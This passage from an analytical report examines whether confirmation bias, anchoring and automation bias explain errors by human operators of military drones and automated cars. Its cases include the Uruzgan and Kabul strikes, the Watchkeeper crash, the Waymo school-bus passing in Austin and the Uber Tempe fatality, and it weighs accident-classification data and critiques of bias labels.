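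Holder points out that the vehicles' presence in the area was all that connected them to the radio messages. The messages justified assigning a high probability to the vehicles being hostile, but the controller spoke as if this were certain, and the team then spent nearly four hours looking for grounds to attack. The rules of engagement required the team to show hostile intent, which in practice meant looking for weapons, the absence of women and children, and movement that resembled an attack.

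The gunship's cameras could not pick out weapons, so the controller called in the Predator. Its crew worked in Nevada, and image analysts in Florida watched the same video. At 5:29, the pilot wondered whether a man was holding something across his chest. The sensor operator said the men had an odd cold spot there. The pilot answered that people had lately been wrapping things in their clothes so that crews could not tell what they were carrying.

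Holder argues that the crew treated not seeing a weapon as a sign that the passengers were trying to hide something. This made it almost impossible for the search to count against the belief that they were fighters. Suppose the crew was 90 percent sure that the passengers were fighters, and that a group of fighters would have let a weapon show by then three times out of four. Seeing no weapon should lower the odds from 9:1 to 2.25:1, or 69 percent. If fighters always hid their weapons, seeing none would not be evidence either way, and the crew should stay at 90 percent. In neither case should failing to see a weapon make the crew more confident.

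The crew and the analysts in Florida eventually agreed that they had seen weapons when the passengers stopped to pray, but there were none. The analysts therefore shared at least one of the crew's mistakes, although they had been more cautious about other things.

At 5:37, the analysts reported at least one child near one of the vehicles. The sensor operator swore, asked for a still picture and doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot asked why the analysts hadn't said "possible child", and complained that they were quick to identify children but not rifles. This is some of the clearest evidence of confirmation bias in the transcript, because the pilot wanted more caution about the sighting of a child, which threatened the belief, and less about sightings of rifles, which supported it.

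By 7:38, the pilot was telling the controller about "two possible children". The controller asked whether these were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about 12, the pilot settled on "adolescents", and the analysts agreed. The controller promised to tell the ground force commander, who would decide on the strike, but added that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous". The video had shown nothing new in those two minutes. A series of changes, each of which would have seemed minor to the person making it, had turned a report of a child into a report of a possible fighter.

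The team interpreted the vehicles' movements just as flexibly. At 5:12, two minutes after the crew began tracking the first vehicle, the pilot reported "definite tactical movement". After the prayers, at about 6:20, the vehicles turned away from the soldiers, which the sensor operator attributed to the direction of the road. By 7:08, the controller thought the vehicles were either trying to get round the soldiers' flank or leaving to avoid a fight, both of which only fighters would do.

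The direction of travel can't distinguish fighters from anyone else if driving towards the soldiers suggests an attack and driving away suggests a flanking move. Some of the later evidence could have. Holder found that the vehicles had passed at least three roads they could have taken back to Kohd. When the helicopters fired at 8:46, the vehicles were at least 12 kilometres from the soldiers.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army investigation, found no evidence that the strike had broken the laws of war or the rules of engagement, according to Holder. But he concluded that it went against the intention of a 2009 directive meant to reduce civilian deaths. McHale most harshly criticised the Predator crew, which had failed to pass on the analysts' assessments that could have prevented the strike. He also criticised how people used the term "positive identification". It means reasonable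 certainty that a target is a legitimate military target, but the team mostly used it to mean that someone had seen a weapon.

Holder accepts much of this but thinks McHale missed the main problem, which was that the team was working together to build a target the rules would allow it to attack. He argues that the task itself gave people a reason to see weapons, adolescents instead of children, and flanking instead of departure. He does not claim that anyone knew the passengers were civilians and lied. He found no point in the transcript where anyone suggested that the passengers might not be Taliban. They were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban has long persecuted, and were travelling together in the dark for safety.

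This account falls between confirmation bias and a lawyer's deliberate case-building, which Nickerson carefully distinguished. The controller's first remark shows that he knew he was building a case, but he also seems to have believed it completely. Holder's explanation improves on one that considers only individual minds because it shows why the analysts' better information had so little effect. The analysts saw the children and said so, but other people then renegotiated the word "children" until it was no longer an obstacle to the strike.

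Some of the transcript supports ordinary confirmation bias more directly. When the passengers got out to pray, the pilot took it as proof that they were Taliban, saying, "I mean seriously, that's what they do." The rules of engagement didn't require the team to find people praying, so the wish to meet those rules doesn't explain the remark. Most Afghans pray, so praying could hardly distinguish fighters from civilians. At 5:40, the crew had similarly told the controller that a scuffle beside one vehicle might involve human shields. Confirmation bias and the wish to meet the rules probably both played a part, with a firm belief making each cue look hostile and the rules determining which cues people argued about.

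Holder admits that one case cannot show how common this is. His argument also depends on transcripts, and people may have had doubts that they did not voice. But he identifies a weakness that more careful checking would not have removed. The team considered only one explanation, while Bayes' rule requires comparing two. A team can look honestly for weapons, children and tactical movement and still never ask who else might be driving three vehicles through the hills at night.

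### Six seconds at West Wales Airport

On 13 June 2018, a Watchkeeper, a British military surveillance drone, crashed during a training exercise at West Wales Airport. Its crew had only seconds to react. Lynch, Banks and colleagues analysed the accident in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* to see what people who supervise ships remotely could learn from it.

They used the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser developed in 1976. It treats expectation, perception and action as a loop. Information from the world activates a schema, a mental template built from past experience. The schema directs what the person does and where they look, which determines what information they get next. In the oil temperature example, a pilot who expects a faulty sensor opens its fault history, finds earlier faults and expects a faulty sensor even more. The loop can also correct a wrong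 expectation if the next piece of information doesn't fit and the person notices.

Lynch and colleagues worked from the official accident report by the Defence Safety Authority, with help from four specialists. They sorted its contents into information from the world, schemas and actions, and placed them in order. They then built a second loop to show what should have happened.

The first pilot had decided to land early because of gusty crosswinds. An automatic system handled the landing. The first pilot read out each stage from a status display, while the second watched for warnings and checked the runway on the drone's video. Just before landing, the second pilot turned the camera to face backwards, the normal way of protecting its lens. The aircraft then began to drift to the right. The second pilot at first called it a drift to the left, perhaps because the camera now faced the other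 way. Drifting was common at this airport, so the crew had no special reason to be alarmed.

The aircraft touched down further along the runway than planned, and air traffic control reported this, but the automatic system did not sense the contact. After a set time without sensing contact, it abandoned the landing, as designed, and climbed away for another attempt. An alert appeared on the status display, but nobody in the control station noticed it.

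Meanwhile, the video showed grass. The crew knew the aircraft had touched down and could see it had left the runway, so they believed it had come to rest on the grass. They also knew from earlier trials that a Watchkeeper slows much faster on grass than on a runway and that the pilot has to cut the engine quickly. Four seconds after the system had begun an abort, the first pilot ordered a manual one and got no response. Two seconds later, the first pilot cut the engine while the aircraft was 40 feet in the air. It glided across a road and hit a tree.

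The crew at West Wales had good evidence that the aircraft had landed. Air traffic control's report had been true, and the picture of grass was accurate. But the crew did not know that the aircraft had taken off again, so their evidence was a few seconds out of date. In Kabul, by contrast, most of the cues had never been good evidence.

Biased interpretation is an unlikely cause, because the crew appear never to have seen the contrary evidence on the status display, which included the alert, the altitude, the climb rate and the artificial horizon. Lynch and colleagues attribute the oversight to the distracting video and to an alert that was hard to see. They call the result a mode error, meaning the pilots acted as though the system was in one mode when it was in another. The Defence Safety Authority likewise listed the crew's loss of awareness as a causal factor and the display as a contributing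 one.

The accident resembles selective search, since pilots who thought the aircraft might be climbing would have checked its altitude at once. But only six seconds passed between the missed ground contact and the engine cut, and even a pilot with no expectations could have spent them looking at the wrong screen. The crew may also have anchored on the words "touched down", but anchoring means adjusting too little from a starting point, and they had almost no time to adjust at all.

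The aircraft didn't respond to the manual abort because it was already doing what the pilot had asked. The lack of response probably had little influence, since by Lynch and colleagues' account the first pilot had announced both the abort and the engine cut before pressing either button. The crew could have taken it as a warning, but to someone who believed the aircraft was on the grass, it could equally have suggested a fault, and so another reason to stop the engine.

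The perceptual cycle model helps explain why the pilots made their decision, which a verdict of pilot error does not, but it is less useful for choosing between causes. Almost any accident can be described as a loop of expectation, action and information once the outcome is known, and Lynch and colleagues inferred the pilots' schemas from an accident report. Researchers could run a stronger test in a simulator by giving some crews the original alert and others a loud, unmistakable one during the same landing. If the crews with the loud alert did not cut the engine, the display would be mostly to blame. If they heard it and cut the engine anyway because they were sure the aircraft was on the grass, the case for biased interpretation would be much stronger.

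## Drivers, safety operators and remote assistants of automated cars

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about it. The assistant gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Investigators of the Kabul and Uruzgan strikes had hours of video and conversation to study, but the assistant in Austin gave only a one-word answer, which is consistent with several explanations.

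### A one-word answer in Austin

The bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street, which has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. It stopped in the right lane at about 7:55 a.m., with its red lights strobing and both stop arms out. The NTSB used video to establish the order of events:

1. The Waymo car, travelling east, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
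3. The Waymo car sent its prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

Some press accounts went further than the investigators. The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reported a finding that the NTSB had not made, as its preliminary report gives no cause. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question to the remote assistant, while the NTSB reported only that three of them had passed before it was sent. If Shepardson is right, the software also treated other drivers'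 behaviour as a reason for doubt, and the same traffic may have misled both the car and the assistant.

Someone who sees a driver pass a bus may conclude that the bus's signals are off, and then mistake a red flash for a reflection. That would be confirmation bias, even though the belief would be only seconds old. However, Waymo's assistants see video from a car only after its software sends a request, so this assistant could have seen only one of the four cars that passed before answering, unless the tool also replayed earlier video.

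It could be sensible to take even that one car into account. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90 percent of drivers pass a bus whose signals are off and 10 percent pass one whose signals are on. An assistant who starts out undecided should be 90 percent sure that the signals are off after seeing one car pass. If the picture is so clear that the assistant is 99 times as likely to see flashing when the signals are on, seeing it should cut that figure to about 8 percent. If the picture is so poor that what the assistant sees is only three times as likely when the signals are on, the figure should still be 75 percent. An assistant with a clear picture therefore neglected the best evidence, while one with a poor picture may have judged the chances correctly.

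"No" would have been a bad answer in either case, because a wrong "No" can send a car towards a child, while a wrong "Yes" only delays the car. With a 25 percent chance that the signals were on, the remote assistant should have answered "Yes" or, if the tool allowed it, reported that the picture was unclear.

Seeing all four cars would probably not have justified much more confidence than seeing one, because the four drivers' actions were not independent evidence. School Transportation News, a trade magazine, reported in January 2026 that Austin's school district, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, now sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Over about 180 school days, that is roughly one pass per bus every 13 days, so six at a single stop is far from normal. Perhaps something about this spot made the signals easy to miss, or the drivers copied one another.

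The wording of the prompt could also have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and doubt about either could produce a "No". Anchoring on the wording is an unlikely explanation, though, because an assistant anchored on the prompt's suggestion of a school bus with active signals would have answered "Yes".

A habit of answering "No" explains this better. Waymo's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to the company's chief safety officer in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If cars often send this prompt about buses whose signals are off, assistants will learn that the usual answer is "No" and may look less carefully. This would resemble the false-alarm effect. Outsiders can't check whether this happens, because Waymo does not disclose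 how often its cars ask for help.

Image quality is harder to judge because the NTSB has not published what was on this assistant's screen. Changing Lanes, a newsletter, describes Waymo's assistants as viewing camera feeds and sensor data. The weather was clear, but the car was facing east about half an hour after sunrise, so glare could have washed out the lights. A still frame could also catch the strobing lights between flashes, when they are dark. These are guesses, but Waymo appears to be interested in the lights. School Bus Fleet, citing the TV station KXAN, reported that the company was working with the school district on tests of stop-arm lighting patterns. Glare would not explain why the three drivers heading west passed the bus, and the stop arms stay extended even when the lights are between flashes.

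The assistant may also have hurried, since Waymo measures its assistants partly on handling time. The NTSB has not reported how long this one took. A recording of the Austin session could show whether the passing car was in view, how large the bus appeared and how long the assistant looked before replying. Interiano said that Aurora makes such recordings, starting as soon as a specialist opens its assistance tool.

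An experiment could go further by showing assistants the same bus with and without passing cars, in clear and in blurred video. If the passing cars changed the assistants' answers only in the blurred video, the assistants would be using the cars sensibly as evidence, but if the cars changed answers when the lights were plainly visible, confirmation bias would be a much better explanation. No published experiment seems to have tested remote assistants this way.

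Neither a missing US driving licence nor an outdated picture seems likely to explain the assistant's mistake, though the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked about both. According to the office, the Waymo assistants without US licences work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The assistant also had to report what the bus was doing, not what the law required. The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a slightly old picture would have shown them too.

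The office also asked why the car followed unsafe advice. Sensors can show that a suggested path is blocked, but this car had requested help with something its software could not determine reliably, so the software had little basis for rejecting the reply.

### Passing buses without bad advice

Waymo cars had been passing school buses for months before this, and the company attributes many of those incidents to its software rather than to human mistakes. The software is supposed to keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, after an update released on 20 August 2025 the software sometimes wrongly classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

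Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks before the assistant's answer. According to Shepardson, the school district had counted at least 19 illegal passes by the December recall. Five happened in November after Waymo had issued an update, but some of those cars may still have been running the old software because the installation took 12 days.

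Remote assistance can also fail without anyone misreading an image. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped sideways during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer contacted Waymo's specialists, waited about 30 seconds to get into the car, and needed nearly another minute to switch off the automation and drive it away. The problems were the car's failure to complete the turn and the time it took to hand over control.

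The NTSB is still investigating the school bus cases. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the agency added another passing, on 25 March, to its investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations under review came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Neither agency has published how many of the later incidents involved a remote assistant's answer. If most did not, the software is still a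 bigger problem than the assistants' answers.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

A driver in the car has a far better view than a remote assistant, but may still see a hazard and not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) studied this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

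The drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their responsibility to supervise it. Reminders during the drive kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers in this part of the analysis, or 28 percent, hit the object while looking at it. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19 and 39 percent.

The figure combines collisions with the car and with the bag. A driver might sometimes reasonably hit the bag because it seems safer than swerving, but hitting a stationary car is much harder to defend.

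Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch, because the drivers expected the automation to deal with the object and it did not. Drivers therefore had to understand that they needed to act, as well as look at the threat.

This doesn't fit confirmation bias very well. The object alone was weak evidence that the automation would fail, because a car that is about to brake for an obstacle looks, at first, just like one that isn't. The absence of braking was stronger evidence, but it came late. Suppose a driver is 99 percent sure that the car will brake. Suppose also that a working system would have started braking by three seconds before impact in 80 percent of cases, and by two seconds before in 98 percent. If the car hasn't started braking at three seconds, the driver should still be about 95 percent sure that it will. At two seconds, the driver should be about 66 percent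 sure. A driver could therefore weigh the evidence perfectly and still have too little time to avoid the crash.

The driver's mistake in this example is waiting at all. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, the driver should brake whenever the chance that the car will fail to respond safely is above 0.1 percent. A driver who is 99 percent confident in the car still sees a 1 percent chance of failure, and so should brake on seeing the object. Drivers who waited must have been even more confident, or had stopped thinking of braking as their decision. Half an hour of smooth driving could hardly justify such confidence about an emergency that the car had not yet faced.

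Automation bias fits better, because the drivers may have taken the car's steady progress as a sign that they didn't need to act. But this was not a typical omission error, because the drivers were looking straight at the object. The 28 percent covers only people who had been supervising the automation. Without knowing how many people would have hit the same object while driving themselves, we can't tell whether the automation caused the crashes.

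A wrong belief about the system seems to explain the result best. The drivers do not appear to have anchored on what they first heard, since that was a warning about the system's limits. Thirty minutes without trouble probably influenced them more. If the car made no noticeable mistakes before the last few seconds, they also had no failures to explain away. Confirmation bias would be more plausible in an owner whose car has nearly hit several stationary vehicles over the past year and who blames each near miss on bad road markings.

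Two later studies developed the idea. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) presents a crash-prediction algorithm named after the expectation mismatch. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) re-examines whether it matters that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. Victor worked on all three studies, so the later two are not independent replications.

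### The safety operator in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety operator had been looking down at a phone. The NTSB's 2019 final report found that the operator looked back at the road about one second before the impact.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 100 metres ahead. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and failed to predict her path correctly. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her, too late for anyone to respond.

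The operator did not see Herzberg until the last second, so there was no earlier sighting to give too little weight. This rules out biased interpretation. Anchoring is just as unlikely, because the operator had no time to form a first judgement about her and then adjust it.

If selective search covered this case, it would cover almost any lapse of attention by someone who felt safe. One could argue that an operator who is sure the car will cope may stop looking for signs that it won't, and this one would almost certainly have watched the road if they had expected trouble. But the same is true of nearly every distracted driver, and the phone provided no evidence about the road, favourable or not.

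The operator's mistake is better described as an omission error, since the operator missed a hazard that the system had not reported. The NTSB named distraction by the operator's phone as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it usually works.

A camera inside the car had filmed the operator, so investigators could be sure that the operator was distracted. If the video had shown the operator watching Herzberg and not braking, they could have ruled out distraction, but they would not have known whether the operator had misjudged Herzberg's movement or was waiting for the car to stop.

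## How common these errors are in practice

The accidents in Kabul, Uruzgan and Austin show what confirmation bias could look like in an operator's work, but they are too few to show how often it occurs. People who try to estimate its frequency often confuse three quantities: how often people err in an experiment once the system is wrong, what share of accidents investigators attribute to bias, and how often operators make biased decisions per mission or per mile. A drone squadron or taxi company most needs the rate per mission or mile, which nobody seems to have measured.

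### From the laboratory to the fleet

In the experiments on automation bias, people followed wrong advice anywhere from less than a tenth of the time to about two-thirds of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the figure for some group of operators is 40 percent, and that 1 readout in 10,000 is wrong. Over 100,000 decisions, the number of wrong readouts they follow is:

100,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.40 = 4.

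A crew that acts on 50 readouts per flight would make this error about once in 500 flights. If 1 readout in 100 were wrong, the same crew would make the error once in five flights, although an experimenter would still measure a 40 percent error rate on wrong readouts.

Experimenters have to make their systems fail often, because at 1 failure in 10,000 they would need a million trials to observe 100 wrong readouts. Operators whose system almost never fails may check it less, which would raise the 40 percent figure. They also risk an aircraft or somebody's life, which might lower it.

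The calculation leaves out operators who discount a correct readout, like the drone pilot who blames falling oil pressure on bad wiring. Counting those errors would require knowing how often operators hold a mistaken belief while the screen shows evidence against it, and no company or air force appears to publish that figure.

The share of accidents due to bias depends on how many accidents have other causes. Suppose operators make 40 biased errors per million decisions and 1 in 20 of these errors ends in an accident, which makes 2 accidents. If other causes add 8 more, bias accounts for 20 percent of accidents. If better engines then reduce the accidents from other causes to 2, the share due to bias rises to 50 percent, although operators err as often as before.

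The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* attributes 40 percent of mishaps with the Shadow drone in fiscal years 2019 to 2021 to human error, compared with 17 percent in the previous three years. Mishaps from human error probably did become more common, because the rate of the less costly classes of mishap nearly doubled. The share alone doesn't show this, since it would have risen just as much if all other mishaps had fallen by about 70 percent. But "human error" covers every botched landing and skipped checklist, so the increase is not evidence about bias in particular.

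### What accident classifications count

Many published counts use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed from US Navy and Marine Corps accident reports. They built on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of an organisation's defences has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. A person who codes an accident with HFACS looks for causes at four levels:

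1. Unsafe acts by the operator.
2. Preconditions for those acts, such as fatigue, wind or poor equipment.
3. Unsafe supervision.
4. Organisational influences, such as budgets and culture.

Unsafe acts divide into skill-based errors, decision errors, perceptual errors and violations. Neither confirmation bias nor anchoring has its own category, and confirmation bias could lie behind acts in any of the last three. If a pilot sees low oil pressure and blames the wiring, a coder would probably record a decision error. If the pilot misread the gauge because they expected a normal value, the coder might record a perceptual error. If they skipped a compulsory check because the question seemed settled, the coder might record a violation.

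The US Department of Defense uses a more detailed version that comes closer. It has codes for operators who understood a warning but ignored it, and for operators who perceived what they expected to perceive. But a pilot who ignores a warning after 20 false alarms would get the same code as one who ignores it to protect a belief.

In *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, Williams (2004) collected data on US military drone accidents for the Federal Aviation Administration. He reported the HFACS results of an Army study and sorted other accidents into categories of his own. *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences in Australia* (2025) provides more recent civilian figures by applying HFACS to the national investigation agency's reports. For each set of accidents, the table shows the category that seems closest to the two biases.

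| Accidents or incidents | Total | Nearest category | Share of human-factor cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army drones, 1995–2003 | 56 | Decision errors | 6 of 18 (33%) | 11% |
| US Hunter, Shadow and Predator drones, to 2004 | 68 | Alerts and alarms | 5 of 28 (18%) | 7% |
| US Navy Pioneer drones, 1986–2002 | 239 | Weather, including pilots' decisions about it | 6 of 68 (9%) | 3% |
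| Australian civilian drones, 2008–2019 | 290 | Decision errors | 9 of 100 (9%) | 3% |

Williams used "alerts and alarms" for cases in which the system failed to alert the crew to an abnormal condition, such as a hot engine, rather than cases in which the crew discounted a warning. Decision errors are a mixed group, and in the Australian reports they came mostly from not following the correct procedure and not knowing the system. One operator planned a flight from a beach in New South Wales using coordinates in the northern hemisphere. When the radio link failed, the drone headed for the wrong place and was lost.

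Many more accidents had causes that are hard to connect with either bias. Landing errors accounted for 46 of the 68 human-factor accidents with the Pioneer, which a pilot standing outside lands by remote control. Left and right are reversed when the aircraft flies towards the pilot. In Australia, 21 pilots misjudged a distance. Anchoring could contribute to such an error if the pilot started from a wrong range figure, but a report that the propeller struck a tree doesn't record any starting figure.

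The records also contain too little detail to show how operators reasoned. Williams often had only a one-sentence description of an accident. Pilots wrote 280 of the 290 Australian reports, and investigators examined only the other ten. A pilot who explained away a warning may still believe the explanation, and so report a mechanical fault. One researcher coded all the Australian reports. The paper also cites a New Zealand finding that operators left more than 85 percent of drone incidents unreported, mostly because they didn't think the incidents were serious enough. The unreported incidents probably include near misses that happened after an operator discounted a warning.

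Larger samples have the same limits. In 2006, Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable applied HFACS to 221 US military drone mishaps and found human factors in the operation of the aircraft in about 60 percent of them. *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) examined 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents for recurring patterns of causes. A pattern such as a confusing display followed by a decision error would be more informative than a count of decision errors, but it would still depend on how the coder read each report, and the database contained only cases in which something had gone wrong.

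### Misidentified civilians

Data on civilian casualties capture errors more like those made in Kabul and Uruzgan. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, has analysed about 2,000 incidents of harm to civilians in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and other conflicts. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) reports that in about half of the Afghan incidents, forces attacked civilians whom they had mistaken for the target. The US military had previously assumed that civilians were harmed because they happened to be near a real target.

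CNA (2018) also put the share at about half, but of casualties rather than incidents. The two measures can differ widely, because a single attack on a convoy may kill more people than a dozen mistakes at checkpoints. Both cover ground troops as well as aircraft, so neither gives a figure for drones.

Lewis and Ilachinski divide misidentification into misperception, where civilians look or behave like a threat, and misassociation, where forces attach correct information about an enemy to the wrong people. In one of CNA's examples, forces in an area with daily attacks mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In a typical misassociation, a drone crew follows a fighter's car, loses track of it in traffic and starts following a civilian's car without noticing. The Kabul strike seems to have involved both errors, misassociation of the car and misperception of the water containers.

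Neither kind of mistake requires bias. At some checkpoints, soldiers warned approaching drivers with green lasers, which the drivers took as a signal to proceed. The soldiers saw a car ignore a warning and fired. They may have been too quick to assume hostility, but even an unbiased soldier would have found the car more threatening after it seemed to ignore the warning, and the colour of the laser explains the shootings better than a fault in anyone's reasoning.

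Bias could also explain more than half of the incidents. In the others, where the target was real or the crew missed the people nearby, a crew that was sure of its target may have searched less carefully for bystanders. Lewis and Ilachinski name people moving into the target area unnoticed as a leading cause of harm, and add that drone operators often zoom in just before firing, which makes such people harder to see. Either the zoomed-in view or a less careful search could cause a crew to miss a child.

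CNA also calculates the share of all strikes that harm civilians. Unlike a count of accidents, this measure accounts for the total number of operations. If 50 of 5,000 strikes harmed civilians and half of those were misidentifications, the rate of harmful misidentification would be 0.5 percent. But the measure leaves out crews who misjudged the evidence but held fire for another reason, and crews who reasoned badly but were right about the target. It also leaves out unreported harm.

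### Remote assistants' mistakes

No company has published an error rate for remote assistants. The wrong answer in Austin is one error out of an undisclosed number of answers, and it came to light only because, unusually, every school bus in the district carries cameras. If an assistant approved a bad path around roadworks, there would be no such cameras to record the error.

A company could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of answers against the recordings, but it would need a large sample. If it checked 1,000 answers and found no mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit in such a case is three divided by the number checked.) At that rate, a fleet that made 10,000 requests a day would receive about 30 wrong answers daily. The audit would also count mistakes of every kind, so it would not show how many came from bias.

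### From an accident to a finding of bias

Because no data set counts these biases directly, a finding of confirmation bias depends on an investigator's reasoning about one event. Written out, the inference has four premises:

1. The operator held a belief before the contrary evidence appeared.
2. The contrary evidence was visible at the time.
3. The operator gave it less weight than it warranted.
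4. The belief was the cause, and not workload, the display or inattention.

If each of four premises is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. An investigator can therefore find every premise convincing even though at least one is probably false.

Recordings can often establish the prior belief. The controller at Uruzgan called the vehicles "bad" almost as soon as he heard of them. The only record from the assistant in Austin is the word "No", and inferring an earlier belief from that answer would be circular. Sometimes no human belief was involved. In November 2000, a Fire Scout, a US Navy drone helicopter, registered its height as 2 feet while hovering at 500 feet because its antennas were damaged. According to Williams, when it was commanded to land, it descended 2 feet and its control system then switched off the engine.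 The Watchkeeper in Wales also lost engine power in mid-air, but in that case a pilot had cut the engine, believing the aircraft was on the ground.

Drone displays make it hard to be sure that the operator could see contrary evidence. In one accident with the Army's Hunter, a ground crew member had switched off the autopilot, and the pilot had no display that showed this. Predator crews had to work through many pages to find some information, and readings they needed to compare were not always on the same page. Investigators therefore have to reconstruct what was on the screen second by second, which is impossible if the ground station did not record it.

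The hardest part is usually judging how much weight the evidence deserved, because the investigator needs to know how likely the cue was under each explanation. For Kabul, this includes how often innocent drivers load water containers into a car, which nobody has counted. Image quality matters too. Margulies (2023) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that the Air Force inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video had played a role in the strike. A blurred picture is weaker evidence that a person is a child, so a crew that gives it little weight may be right to do so. But it is also weaker evidence that a container holds explosives, so poor video can't excuse a crew for becoming nearly sure that it does.

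The last premise can be in doubt even when the other three are secure, because something else may have caused the error. A Predator pilot needed about seven seconds and four menus to turn off the autopilot, so the menus, rather than the pilot's beliefs, might explain a slow response to an emergency. The organisation may also supply one-sided evidence. Lewis and Ilachinski observe that military studies of daily life around a target tend to include the locations of threats but not those of civilian or humanitarian organisations. An analyst with only that information could weigh it correctly and still lean towards seeing a threat.

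This premise is stricter than necessary if it means that bias must be the only cause. To show that bias contributed, an investigator need only show that the operator would probably have acted differently after weighing the evidence properly. The Air Force made roughly this claim about the Kabul strike, naming confirmation bias as one of several causes. The headline of Mahshie (2021), *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, mentions only that cause.

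An investigator needs even more evidence to conclude that anchoring occurred. They have to show that a different first value or label would have led to a different final judgement, and they cannot repeat the accident to test this.

### Hindsight, labels and expertise

Hindsight bias makes the second and third premises look stronger than they are. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them an ending, which varied from person to person. They tended to rate that ending as more likely than did people who were told none, and to see the facts that pointed to it as more relevant. Most didn't realize that knowing the ending had influenced them. An investigator who knows that children died in a courtyard will therefore see the child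 on the video more easily than the crew could, and will struggle to set that knowledge aside.

However, some evidence of bias does not depend on the outcome. The Predator pilot at Uruzgan wanted more caution in identifying children than in identifying rifles, which was a double standard regardless of who was in the vehicles. To judge other evidence without hindsight, investigators could stop the recording just before the decision, mix it with recordings of harmless missions, and ask what experienced crews see when they don't know the outcomes. No public investigation of a drone strike seems to have done this.

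Sidney Dekker, a researcher on accidents and human error, argues that labels such as "complacency" tend to replace an explanation, because they redescribe what went wrong in psychological terms. If the only sign of confirmation bias is that the analysts misread the evidence, saying that confirmation bias caused the misreading explains nothing. Dekker would rather have investigators work out why the operators' actions made sense to them at the time.

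So many biases have been named that it is easy to misjudge how common they are in practice. The National Research Council mentions that Wikipedia listed 92 biases in decisions, beliefs and behaviour, and almost any bad decision must resemble one of them. It also describes an analysis of the 1996 Mount Everest disaster, in which eight climbers died in a storm, that suggested three biases: reluctance to waste effort already spent, overconfidence, and too much reliance on recent good weather. All three fit the story, but to learn whether any of them caused the deaths, one would also have to study expeditions that pressed on for the same reasons and came back safely.

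In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker's criticism of similar concepts. They argued that terms such as situation awareness and complacency are useful because researchers can measure them separately and use them to predict performance. This argument works for confirmation bias in the laboratory, where Cook and Smallman could compare analysts' choices with evidence they knew to be balanced. It works less well after an accident, because nobody can then test the operator for the bias.

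It is hard to tell how common these errors are, partly because many experiments measure groups. In a typical anchoring experiment, each person sees only one anchor, so no single answer shows how far that person moved. The National Research Council describes one such experiment in which the size of people's estimates was unrelated to their scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, so it isn't obvious that a clever operator is safer.

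Dekker's objection is therefore strongest against a verdict that only names the bias. An account of which cue the operator dismissed, when, and what reason they gave is already the kind of explanation he wants, and little would be lost by removing the term "confirmation bias" from it.

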